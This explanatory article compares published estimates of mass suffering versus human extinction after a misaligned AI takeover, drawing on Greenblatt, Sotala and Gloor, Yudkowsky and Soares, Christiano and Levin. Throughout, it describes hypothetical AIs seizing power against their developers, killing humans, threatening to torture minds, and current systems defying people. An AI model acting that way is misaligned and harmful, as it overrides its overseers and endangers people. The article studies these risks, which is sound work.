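# Published estimates of how likely mass suffering is, compared with extinction, after an AI takeover

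## What is being compared when people weigh suffering against extinction?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, gains effectively all power against their wishes. Most writing on the subject treats human extinction as the main danger, on the reasoning that a powerful system with no interest in people would destroy them as a by-product of whatever else it was doing. A smaller literature covers outcomes with enormous suffering, and several authors have roughly estimated how likely those outcomes are compared with extinction. Their estimates are hard to compare because they often define suffering differently and consider different victims.

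### What could happen to people after a takeover

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition of takeover than most. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other human group can be controlling them. The definition also excludes cases where the AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

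Humanity could then meet one of four broad fates. Extinction means that every human dies. Neglect means that the AI leaves humans alive without caring how they fare. Preservation means that the AI keeps people alive on purpose, because it cares about them a little or because some other powerful party would pay it to. Preserved people might not have good lives. Redwood Research mentions an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or that scans their brains and runs them as software. A worse-than-death outcome means that the AI keeps humans alive in a state they would judge worse than dying.

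These categories overlap. Redwood Research expects that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would eventually kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. If that is right, pure neglect would lead to extinction, and most of the probability that a forecaster assigns to neglect belongs under extinction.

"Worse than death" also covers a wide range of outcomes. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were rating conditions they might face, and people often rate a condition differently once they live with it. The paper places prolonged torture with no chance of rescue at the other extreme. A forecaster who takes the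 phrase to include lifelong confinement will give a higher probability than one who takes it to mean only torture.

### How much suffering makes an s-risk

In the usual definition, which comes from Sotala and Gloor, a suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. They quote published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. In populations that large, even if only a tiny fraction of lives were spent in misery, the total suffering would exceed that of all history. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

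They then separate three grades of outcome:

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering outcome | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers so much that the total overwhelms all suffering in Earth's history |
| Net suffering outcome | At some time, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones |
| Pan-generational net suffering outcome | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live |

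One outcome can meet several of these tests. Sotala and Gloor compare such outcomes with extinction using a deliberately crude score of +1 for a predominantly happy life, −1 for a predominantly unhappy one, and 0 for never existing, so an empty world scores zero. A world with a net suffering outcome scores below zero for as long as the imbalance lasts, though a later and larger population of happy people could bring the total back up. In a pan-generational outcome, the total never recovers. An astronomical outcome may score very well overall, since the victims can be a small minority. Whether an s-risk is worse than extinction therefore depends on its grade and on whether one thinks happiness can make up for torment. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept an astronomical or a net suffering outcome if it came with a greater good, but they would always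 reject a pan-generational one.

The lowest grade is so broad that it caused some trouble. A conference talk, Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), described s-risks as the worst existential risks, with the largest possible scope and severity, but defined them in nearly the same words as Sotala and Gloor. Taken literally, that definition also includes futures where almost everybody thrives.

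Althaus and Gloor use a different standard in their essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016, last edited in 2019). The suffering must be significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the average amount across possible futures, weighted by the probability of each. The comparison includes only suffering that present-day action could influence.

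An example from the essay shows how much the two definitions can differ. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. If the unhappiness is severe, this is an s-risk on the 2017 definition, although only one being in ten billion is unhappy. Now suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a different future with 10^35 miserable lives. That possibility alone adds 10^33 miserable lives to the suffering they expect. The event's 10^25 is a hundred-millionth of that, which is negligible under the current, relative definition. For someone who thinks the second future practically impossible and expects only 10^26 miserable lives in total, the same event makes up a tenth of the total and plausibly does count. Althaus and Gloor call the event an s-risk without qualification, but under their current wording the label depends on what else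 one expects of the future.

Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sets another threshold, requiring the suffering to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. He excludes today's factory farming on that ground. Farmers slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year, so even the torment of all eight billion living humans, an outcome worse than death for the whole of humanity, might well not count as an s-risk.

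### Extinction and mass suffering can happen together

Human extinction and mass suffering can both follow an AI takeover, because an AI that had killed every human could still create other minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that builds worker minds able to feel pain, or that runs simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious. Neither activity requires a living human. Since the two outcomes can overlap, their probabilities need not add up to one, and a high estimate for extinction is not by itself a reason to lower the estimate for suffering.

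Redwood Research defines extinction as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. The definition excludes anything the AI later does with simulated humans who do not descend from people now living. If an AI killed everyone and then simulated billions of human-like beings in pain, the outcome would therefore count as extinction, even though it also involved mass suffering.

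Redwood Research also counts people as "dead" if an AI alters them without their informed consent in a way they would consider at least as bad as death. It does the same for people whom an AI uploads (copies into software) and who object because of what happens afterwards. Its estimate of deaths therefore includes some outcomes that are worse than death.

Estimates depend at least as much on whose suffering an author has in mind. Baumann divides s-risks into those that affect humans, nonhuman animals and artificial minds. He draws his examples mainly from the last two groups because he thinks people are more likely to neglect them. Many AI safety researchers are concerned first with people alive today. One author can therefore call torment very unlikely while another calls astronomical suffering quite likely, even if they agree about what an AI would do.

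Estimates that cover all minds also depend on whether digital minds can suffer. DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that they might be able to according to some theories of consciousness, but that this is philosophically controversial. Sotala and Gloor write that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to run huge numbers of them. Someone who believes that no software can suffer will give a low figure for most s-risks from AI, however dangerous they think the AI is.

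### One belief, several percentages

A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given that something else has happened, in this case a takeover. An unconditional probability also accounts for the chance that no takeover happens. The numbers below are an invented example of what one forecaster expects *if* a takeover happens. "Mass suffering" here means suffering on the scale of an s-risk, in minds of any kind.

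| Given a takeover | Mass suffering | No mass suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Some humans survive | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Extinction has a probability of 70% here and mass suffering 40%. They sum to 110% because 30% of the cases contain both. Suppose the forecaster also puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, and the chance that an AI keeps living humans in a worse-than-death state at 5% given a takeover. All of these figures then describe the same set of beliefs:

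| Question put to the forecaster | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is mass suffering, given a takeover? | 40% |
| How likely is mass suffering, given a takeover that some humans survive? | 33% |
| How likely is a takeover that leads to mass suffering? | 8% |
| How likely is a worse-than-death outcome for living humans, given a takeover? | 5% |
| How likely is a takeover that leads to such an outcome? | 1% |

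The highest answer is forty times the lowest. Two forecasters can also reach similar overall probabilities for different reasons. A second forecaster who thinks a takeover is 90% likely, and mass suffering only 10% likely if it happens, would put the chance of a takeover that leads to mass suffering at 9%. That is close to the first forecaster's 8%, but the first forecaster thinks mass suffering is four times as likely if a takeover happens.

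Multiplying by the chance of a takeover doesn't change the ratio between suffering and extinction. With a 20% chance of takeover, 40 to 70 becomes 8 to 14. The ratio can change when an estimate includes other causes. If the first forecaster sees a 5% chance of mass suffering in the 80% of cases without a takeover, perhaps because humans mistreat digital workers, that adds 4 percentage points and raises the total to 12%. Extinction has other causes too. Publishing an all-cause figure is legitimate, but readers can't work out how much of it comes from takeover without a breakdown.

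The term "existential risk" creates a similar difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it for outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor complain that this definition groups extinction with futures full of suffering, and that many people then use the term as if it meant only extinction. A probability of existential catastrophe from AI may therefore already include some of the suffering outcomes that a reader wants to compare with it.

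### Two ways of sorting the causes

An AI could cause suffering for instrumental or value-driven reasons. Suffering is instrumental when it serves some other goal. For example, an AI whose only goal is to build factories might give its worker minds a capacity for pain because pain steers behaviour efficiently. Suffering is value-driven when the AI's final goals, those it pursues for their own sake, include suffering or something that contains it. This could result from a near miss, where the AI's goals are close to human values but differ in a harmful way.

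Baumann's typology, which DiGiovanni also adopts, sorts s-risks differently. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal produces a great deal of suffering as a side effect. Agential s-risks arise when an agent intentionally causes harm. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be the suffering of wild animals from hunger, disease and predation, if such suffering turned out to be common across the cosmos.

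The distinction between incidental and agential suffering differs from the one between instrumental and value-driven suffering, because an AI can cause suffering intentionally without valuing it. Suppose two powerful AIs are in conflict and one of them cares about suffering. The other can threaten to torture large numbers of minds unless it gets its way, and may carry out the threat if its rival refuses. The torture is intentional, so Baumann classes such threats as agential s-risks. Yet the AI that makes the threat may have no wish for anyone to suffer, and would have preferred its rival to give in. DiGiovanni says that an AI could have the creation of suffering as either an intrinsic or an instrumental goal.

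The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. An agent might value wild nature for its own sake and spread it to many planets, along with the suffering of the animals in it. This route is value-driven because the agent's final goal calls for something that contains suffering, but the suffering itself is a side effect.

| | Instrumental route | Value-driven route |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Worker minds that feel pain; conscious simulations run for research | Wild nature spread across planets for its own sake |
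| Agential | Torture carried out as a threat | Cruelty or revenge that the AI wants for its own sake |

Natural s-risks are not in the table because no agent causes them, and Baumann finds them less worrying than the other two types. The agential row requires the most care from readers of estimates, because an argument that few AIs would want suffering for its own sake applies to the right-hand cell but does not rule out the left-hand one.

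Baumann and DiGiovanni both include in the agential category suffering caused by sadistic or vengeful people who gain control of powerful technology, and DiGiovanni warns that progress in aligning AI with its users could make such people more dangerous. A dictator who uses an obedient AI to torment a population might cause an s-risk, but this is not an AI takeover, because a human is still in command. Some published estimates of suffering from AI include this case anyway, so an estimate can be high even if the person who made it thinks that misaligned AI would almost never torture anyone.

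## How likely is human extinction if misaligned AI takes over?

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% if misaligned AIs take over. He also expects a takeover to kill around half of the people now living, on average across all outcomes, including extinction.

Greenblatt published the notes in autumn 2025. He calls them low-effort and offers every number as a guess. He began writing them to explain why he thought the danger was much higher than someone else did, though many who replied thought it was even higher.

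### How the estimate fits together

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. Industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product, for example if AIs boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. An AI could also want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Finally, killing people could help an AI seize or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could kill many more.

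| Cause | Chance of extinction | Chance that many or most people die | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Motives to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% | No figure |
| The takeover itself | 5% | No figure | 25% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if expansion does not cause extinction.

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation fails to protect them, which makes the chance of survival 68%, rounded to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Including this possibility cuts the chance that the motivation fails to about 15% and raises the chance of survival to 72%. Survival is slightly more likely still because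 some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes the 15% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt gives much less weight to AIs that want people dead. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up with preferences about them, but he thinks an AI reflecting on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now.

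Deaths from the takeover itself are the hardest to estimate, and Greenblatt thinks they could range from almost nobody to most of humanity. A weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would have more trouble securing its position while they were alive. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, he says that human coups are moderately persuasive evidence for a low death toll, since they typically kill only a small share of a country's population. Readers objected that coup leaders want people to rule, or at least foreign buyers who might impose sanctions after a massacre, and that an AI would need neither. He replied that killing people early could provoke a stronger human response, and that the AI could build up power over time instead. He accepted that mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because only one of them has to benefit from killing people.

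The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to "~25%". If the causes were independent, the chance of extinction would be about 22%, because the survival chances of 85%, 96% and 95% multiply to 77.5%. Greenblatt does not claim that the causes are independent.

The same figures imply that about half of people would die on average. Extinction contributes 25 percentage points, and the other 75% of cases, in which he expects about 35% of people to die, add 26. He does not show how he reached 35%, but combining his estimates for three causes of death gives 36%. Expansion kills about 16% of people on average if it stops short of extinction, the takeover kills about 21% once its own extinction cases are removed, and hostile motives kill perhaps 3%.

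These totals include people Greenblatt counts as dead because an AI altered or uploaded them against their will. He notes in a footnote that living people could face other outcomes as bad as death or worse, but he gives no separate figure for those outcomes. The 75% chance of avoiding extinction therefore covers everything from comfortable survival to torment, and subtracting his numbers from 100% doesn't give the probability of an outcome worse than death.

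People disagree about whether to count uploaded humans as dead. One commenter suggested that many people, especially religious people who expect their souls to live on, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. Another thought most people would accept uploading once they understood it. Greenblatt is inclined not to call it death if the person would be fine with it on reflection, and he says that counting it either way makes little difference to his numbers.

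### Why sparing humans might be cheap

Greenblatt's main argument against near-certain extinction is that an AI would lose very little by keeping humans alive. An AI with effectively all power on Earth could go on to use the resources of many galaxies, and sparing humans would only slightly delay its expansion. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then move people into them, pausing as needed to avoid killing them. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Some galaxies would recede out of reach in that time, but they would probably amount to well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use.

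Preserving the Earth itself would take more of the AI's resources, though he still guesses less than a billionth. Keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. So an AI that cared about humans only very slightly could still find it worthwhile to keep them alive.

A reader who replied to the notes gave an example in which an AI loses one unit of value for every human it kills, gains ten from giving humans a star to use as they like, and gains a thousand from using that star itself. The AI would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, which is far more than the solar system is worth to it but far less than the reachable universe is. It would therefore slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone, but it would not give humans any stars.

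The AI's motivation to spare humans could come from its own preferences or from the prospect of a reward. Aliens it meets later might reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between parties that cannot communicate but can each predict how the other would behave. For example, a distant civilisation that cares about species like ours might favour AIs that it predicts would spare their creators. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care whether such species survive, but the AI would also have to take these arrangements seriously.

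In comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives about a 35% chance that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gives about a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, assuming that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 84%, close to the 85% in the notes. But they are not independent, and the 75% depends on conditions that may not hold. Greenblatt agrees that evidence against one would count against the other. For instance, if humans would not, on reflection, bother to rescue other humans in this position, he would expect less from both AIs and aliens.

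Even a real motivation might not be enough. Greenblatt discusses several ways it could fail, which together make up the 20% in his calculation:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than a tiny share of the future. He notes that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans.
- Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to coordinate. Any one of them that stopped to protect people could lose a large share of its resources to its rivals.
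- The AI might make a mistake or never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their main work, though an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to do so.

After more reflection, Greenblatt became a little less optimistic. He now gives perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something similarly bad to them, up from 25% for a high fraction dying. He puts the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%, but doesn't make clear whether this covers expansion alone, which was 15% in the notes, or all causes. If it covers expansion alone, the earlier multiplication gives a total of about 32%; otherwise, his overall estimate is unchanged. He attributes much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

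### Would an AI care even slightly?

The reader with the numerical example accepted the logic but not the probabilities. He gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about humans even a little. He put about 1% on preferences left over from training, about 1% on acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe's history, and 5–10% on trade with aliens. He reasoned that if developers could make an AI care about humans properly, they would probably have avoided a takeover. If some human-related goal survived in a hostile AI, he expected it to produce something like crude simulated humans who constantly praise the AI.

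Most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the chance that the AI cares slightly about people. If that chance is 10–15% and Greenblatt's other assumptions stay the same, people survive the AI's industrial expansion in only about one takeover in ten, compared with his estimate of about three in four.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the argument that an AI might spare humanity because doing so would take so little of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would give up that share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but does not give people $77.18, the same share of his wealth,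 just because they ask.

The comparison shows that people don't give something away just because it would cost them little, but Greenblatt already assumes that the AI needs a motive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher with a similar view, points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment and honouring gods. So people's refusal to fund many other things is little evidence of whether an AI would use a tiny share of its resources to keep humans alive.

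A better objection appears in the comments on the Redwood Research notes. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with humans in it but find something it wanted more each time it decided how to use a galaxy's worth of resources. Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up small amounts of resources to keep people alive however rich it became. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

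One commenter estimated that the matter needed to support a human in minimal comfort for a second could instead perform about 10^39 computations, roughly what all of today's computers would do in three billion years. Both sides can accept that this is an enormous amount of computation and also a negligible fraction of what the AI would have. Whether the absolute amount or the fraction matters depends on the form of the AI's preferences, and nobody in the exchange had direct evidence of what a superintelligence's preferences would be.

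### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they insist that they are not exaggerating. The claim is conditional on building superintelligence, not on a takeover, so it covers both the AI gaining control and everyone then dying. Anyone who considers the claim near-certain must consider both steps near-certain. A book review on the forum LessWrong endorsed the claim but added "probably" before "dies".

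They answer the argument about slight care in an online supplement to the book. An earlier post by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), had already set out the basic position that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. In a Bankless podcast Q&A, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would only need to care "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity, but thought that achieving this was basically the same problem as making it care completely.

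In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from whatever they encounter in training, but they suppose for the sake of argument that one does. This hypothetical AI has millions or billions of preferences, and one of them leads it to spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares still expect this to go wrong, because an AI's preferences would distort one another. Humans who want to conserve nature might still edit out parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans would probably want to edit humans too.

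The phrase also has many readings. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's desires for spite and vengeance as well as their kinder ones, creating a world full of pain and cruelty. It might put digitised humans in a simulation and not intervene, letting the first few to master the environment rule as dictators until the stars died out. Or it might count nearly all life forms equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the AI never to start down this path.

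Several of these outcomes would not count as extinction, and some might be worse than death. According to a footnote, an AI that absorbed preferences from its training data with no bias towards the things people like would care about Hell about as much as Heaven. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for doubting that slight care would save humanity are therefore also reasons to worry about any humans it did save.

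*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* predicts that a superintelligence would "just kill us — but only mostly". The AI might store records of human brains and occasionally run them in a controlled setting. In the most plausible story the piece offers of humans living on, aliens buy those records and run digital copies of people in a zoo, which it does not present as a happy ending. On this view, living humans are unlikely to suffer for long after a takeover because almost none would be left.

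An AI might instead keep people because they are useful, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that humans are almost never the best solution to a problem. Teams of humans and AIs play chess better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone, and a superintelligence that wanted diverse advice could design minds far more varied than ours.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, using an economic model of a misaligned, acquisitive AI that can either trade with humans or steal from them. If it steals too much, people flee and its future income falls, so it takes only part of what they make. People can also threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which makes stealing unprofitable and forces a patient AI to pay in advance. The argument depends on the AI wanting what humans produce. If Yudkowsky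 and Soares are right that it could make everything better and more cheaply itself, the threat to produce less would not deter it. An AI that paid people and mostly kept its promises would also fall outside Greenblatt's definition of takeover, so the model is more relevant to whether a takeover happens than to what follows one.

The claim that caring about humans is a narrow target relies on counting the possible kinds of mind, which doesn't settle how likely each one is. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes pointed out that developers do not choose minds at random and are deliberately trying to build something like our own. Greenblatt added that humans place some weight on what other intelligent beings want, although this too is a narrow target among all possible minds. His critics replied that he was generalising from a single example and that minds formed in other circumstances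 would probably want other things. They also objected that if AIs easily acquired such respect for others' wishes, alignment would be fairly easy, because developers would only need to strengthen it.

### Estimates from Christiano and Levin

Christiano published a set of his own probabilities in 2023. Unlike Greenblatt's, they are unconditional.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
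| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – by smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |

He defines powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He expects almost all of the takeover risk to fall within the same ten years, so dividing 11% by 22%, and leaving out the 9%, gives about a 50% chance that most humans die if AI takes over. He defines "most" as more than half of humanity, so this is not an estimate of extinction, although he says the probability he gives for most people dying is fairly close to the fraction of people he expects to die. He and Greenblatt roughly agree on that expected fraction.

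They differ somewhat on the causes. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for mass death is conflict between powerful AI systems, where a delay of a few days could make one of them lose a war even though it would barely set back the AIs as a group. He considers complete indifference to humans a possible but less likely cause. He also warns against taking his numbers too literally, saying they have about half a significant figure and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

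Summaries often lose these distinctions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists Christiano at about 50% for "p(doom)", which it describes as typically meaning the probability of human extinction this century. The closest figure in his 2023 list is 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI. That includes 22% for takeover, whether or not people die, and another 15% for problems such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Definitions of the term also vary. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

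In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on LessWrong, John Clark Levin puts expected deaths at around 89% if AI takes over. He expects either very few people or nearly everyone to die. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so an AI that had not yet disarmed them would have to exterminate them or lose. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they collapse, after which deaths rise very quickly. Finally, he compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Among crashes that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Levin acknowledges that the analogy is loose, and it is weak evidence about an AI powerful enough to choose how many people to spare.

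Levin's remaining reason more directly challenges the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity. When current AI systems defy people, he writes, they usually do so after lapsing into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might never weigh what it would give up by sparing humanity against the galaxies it would lose, and might kill everyone even at great loss and risk to itself.

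Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures don't assume a takeover. They match his 89% if AI takes over in the first two outcomes and the second kills half of humanity on average. The chance of extinction or a tiny remnant, given a takeover, would then be about 78%. His probability of literal extinction can be no higher than that, because the 78% also covers the remnant, including some futures in which the last humans might prefer to be dead.

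## What have researchers who specialise in suffering risks concluded?

Researchers who specialise in suffering risks (s-risks) have mostly described their likelihood in words, whereas Greenblatt, Christiano and Levin all give percentages for what they expect. In 2017, two s-risk researchers said s-risks were comparable in probability to extinction. In 2023, another said the worst s-risks were much less likely than extinction. Neither judgment assumes an AI takeover or includes a number.

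Most of these researchers belong to one small circle. Althaus, Gloor, Sotala, Daniel, Tomasik and DiGiovanni all worked for or published with the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Baumann and Vinding write for the Center for Reducing Suffering. They cite each other's essays and comment on each other's drafts, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

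### Many possible routes to suffering

In 2016 Althaus and Gloor concluded that the probability of astronomical suffering is "significant", though difficult to assess. They call it "a likely outcome" in a heading, but in the text below they say only that the chance of at least one such scenario "may be fairly high". They give no number and do not compare the probability with that of extinction. Their judgment covers suffering caused by humans who settle space as well as by misaligned AI.

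Their main argument is that many different routes could lead to mass suffering. An AI with no concern for suffering would need to find only one useful plan that involved a great deal of it. Even if each scenario is improbable, the chance that at least one comes true can be high. They cite psychological research in which people underestimated such combined probabilities, and even rated the chance that something on a list would happen as lower than the chance of one particular item on it.

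The strength of the argument depends on how likely each route is. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, but ten with a 0.1% chance each give only 1%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent, because most of those that start with an AI require digital minds to be capable of suffering. If the chance of that is 30%, the combined chance of all routes through digital minds cannot exceed 30%, however many there are.

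If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more. Most of that expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it, so they are less confident that the median future will be good. Some prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had told them privately that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor reply that nobody understands the distant future well enough to justify such a ratio. Their argument is a good reason to reject the ratio, but someone who accepts the argument could still put the chance of an s-risk at 5% or at 50%.

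### "Comparable" to extinction

A year later, Sotala and Gloor described s-risks in their abstract as "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". In the body of the paper, they try to show only that s-risks have "some reasonable probability" and could come about in several plausible ways. They don't estimate the probability of either an s-risk or extinction, so the paper doesn't establish the comparison in its abstract.

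Much of their discussion of likelihood concerns futures in which no superintelligence is in control. They first cite Bostrom's argument that an advanced civilisation could make every life worth living, and that hardly anyone wants the future to go badly. They reply that people often fail to use technology to improve lives. When they wrote, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Technology had also made factory farming possible.

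Sotala and Gloor also give two arguments against their own position. One is that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming exists because it is an efficient way to produce meat, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, people would abandon factory farming out of the same laziness. The other argument, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that some civilisations might devote resources to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others to producing suffering. Even a weak preference for pleasure could then tip the overall balance towards happiness. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a net suffering outcome less likely, unless a single ruling power without compassion prevents anyone from creating the happiness. A misaligned AI that had taken over could be such a power, so Shulman's argument is least reassuring in the case of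 a takeover.

"Comparable" therefore applies to s-risks from all causes, including human cruelty and economic competition. It also applies to all three of the paper's grades of suffering outcome, and the lowest grade is much easier to reach than the highest. Someone could agree with the abstract and still think suffering after an AI takeover is far less likely than extinction.

### Does a plausible story make suffering nearly as likely?

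Max Daniel, who then represented the Foundational Research Institute, made a slightly weaker claim in his 2017 conference talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He said that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk", but later in the talk he compared them with AI-related existential risks instead. The change matters because he had defined s-risks as a type of existential risk, so they can't be more likely than existential risks as a whole.

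Daniel starts from the common reaction that cosmic suffering is absurd. People tend to underrate unprecedented events because they judge likelihood partly by how easily they can recall an example. He then argues that an s-risk would take only two developments, both of which people already have other reasons to expect. The first is artificial sentience, meaning machines that can have experiences, which most current theories in the philosophy of mind allow in principle. The second is superintelligent AI, which could cause suffering by accident, as a means to something else, or in a conflict, without anyone wanting suffering for its own sake. Because people worried about AI already discuss these possibilities, he concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who fears extinction from AI but not s-risks.

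A gap in this reasoning is that most of Daniel's scenarios require machines that can feel, whereas an AI could kill everyone even if no machine can ever feel anything. Artificial sentience may be a familiar idea, but it is still an extra condition.

Two further conditions are that the AI creates enormous numbers of sentient minds and that enough of them suffer severely. The table below shows what happens if each of the three conditions has the same probability once the earlier ones hold. The figures are invented, apart from Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover. The last column uses 90% for someone who thinks extinction is very likely.

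| Chance of each condition | Chance of mass suffering, given a takeover | Compared with extinction at 25% | Compared with extinction at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | Three times as likely | Four-fifths as likely |
| 50% | 12.5% | Half as likely | A seventh as likely |
| 20% | 0.8% | A thirtieth as likely | Less than a hundredth as likely |

A careful person could call all three conditions plausible in any of these rows. Daniel's argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses s-risks as science fiction while taking extinction from AI seriously. But we can't tell from it which row is right, and the comparison also depends on how likely extinction is. For suffering to be "not much more unlikely" than extinction, its odds need to be only moderately high on Greenblatt's view of extinction, but very high on Yudkowsky's.

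Some of Daniel's other remarks are more cautious. He accepts that s-risks "may be unlikely", but denies that his case resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should obey God to avoid hell however unlikely it is that God exists. He says that forecasts of s-risks rest on scientific theories and knowledge of the world, and that this kind of reasoning could in principle show that the risk is "not negligibly small".

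### What colleagues thought in 2018

The strongest claim from this group is secondhand and comes from a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). The host, Lucas Perry, described s-risks as huge in scope but low in probability. Sotala replied that some people at his institute felt that extreme suffering might be very plausible and "may be even more probable than risks of extinction", though he said this depends on many assumptions. He didn't name the colleagues or the assumptions, so readers can't tell whether the claim was about AI takeover or the future in general.

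Sotala's view was milder. He said it was impossible to give probability estimates, but that an s-risk seemed plausible and had a reasonable probability. Towards the end, Perry, the host, summed up s-risks as about as probable as existential risks, and Sotala agreed. Perry had moved from "low" to "comparable" in about an hour, although he had heard no numerical estimates.

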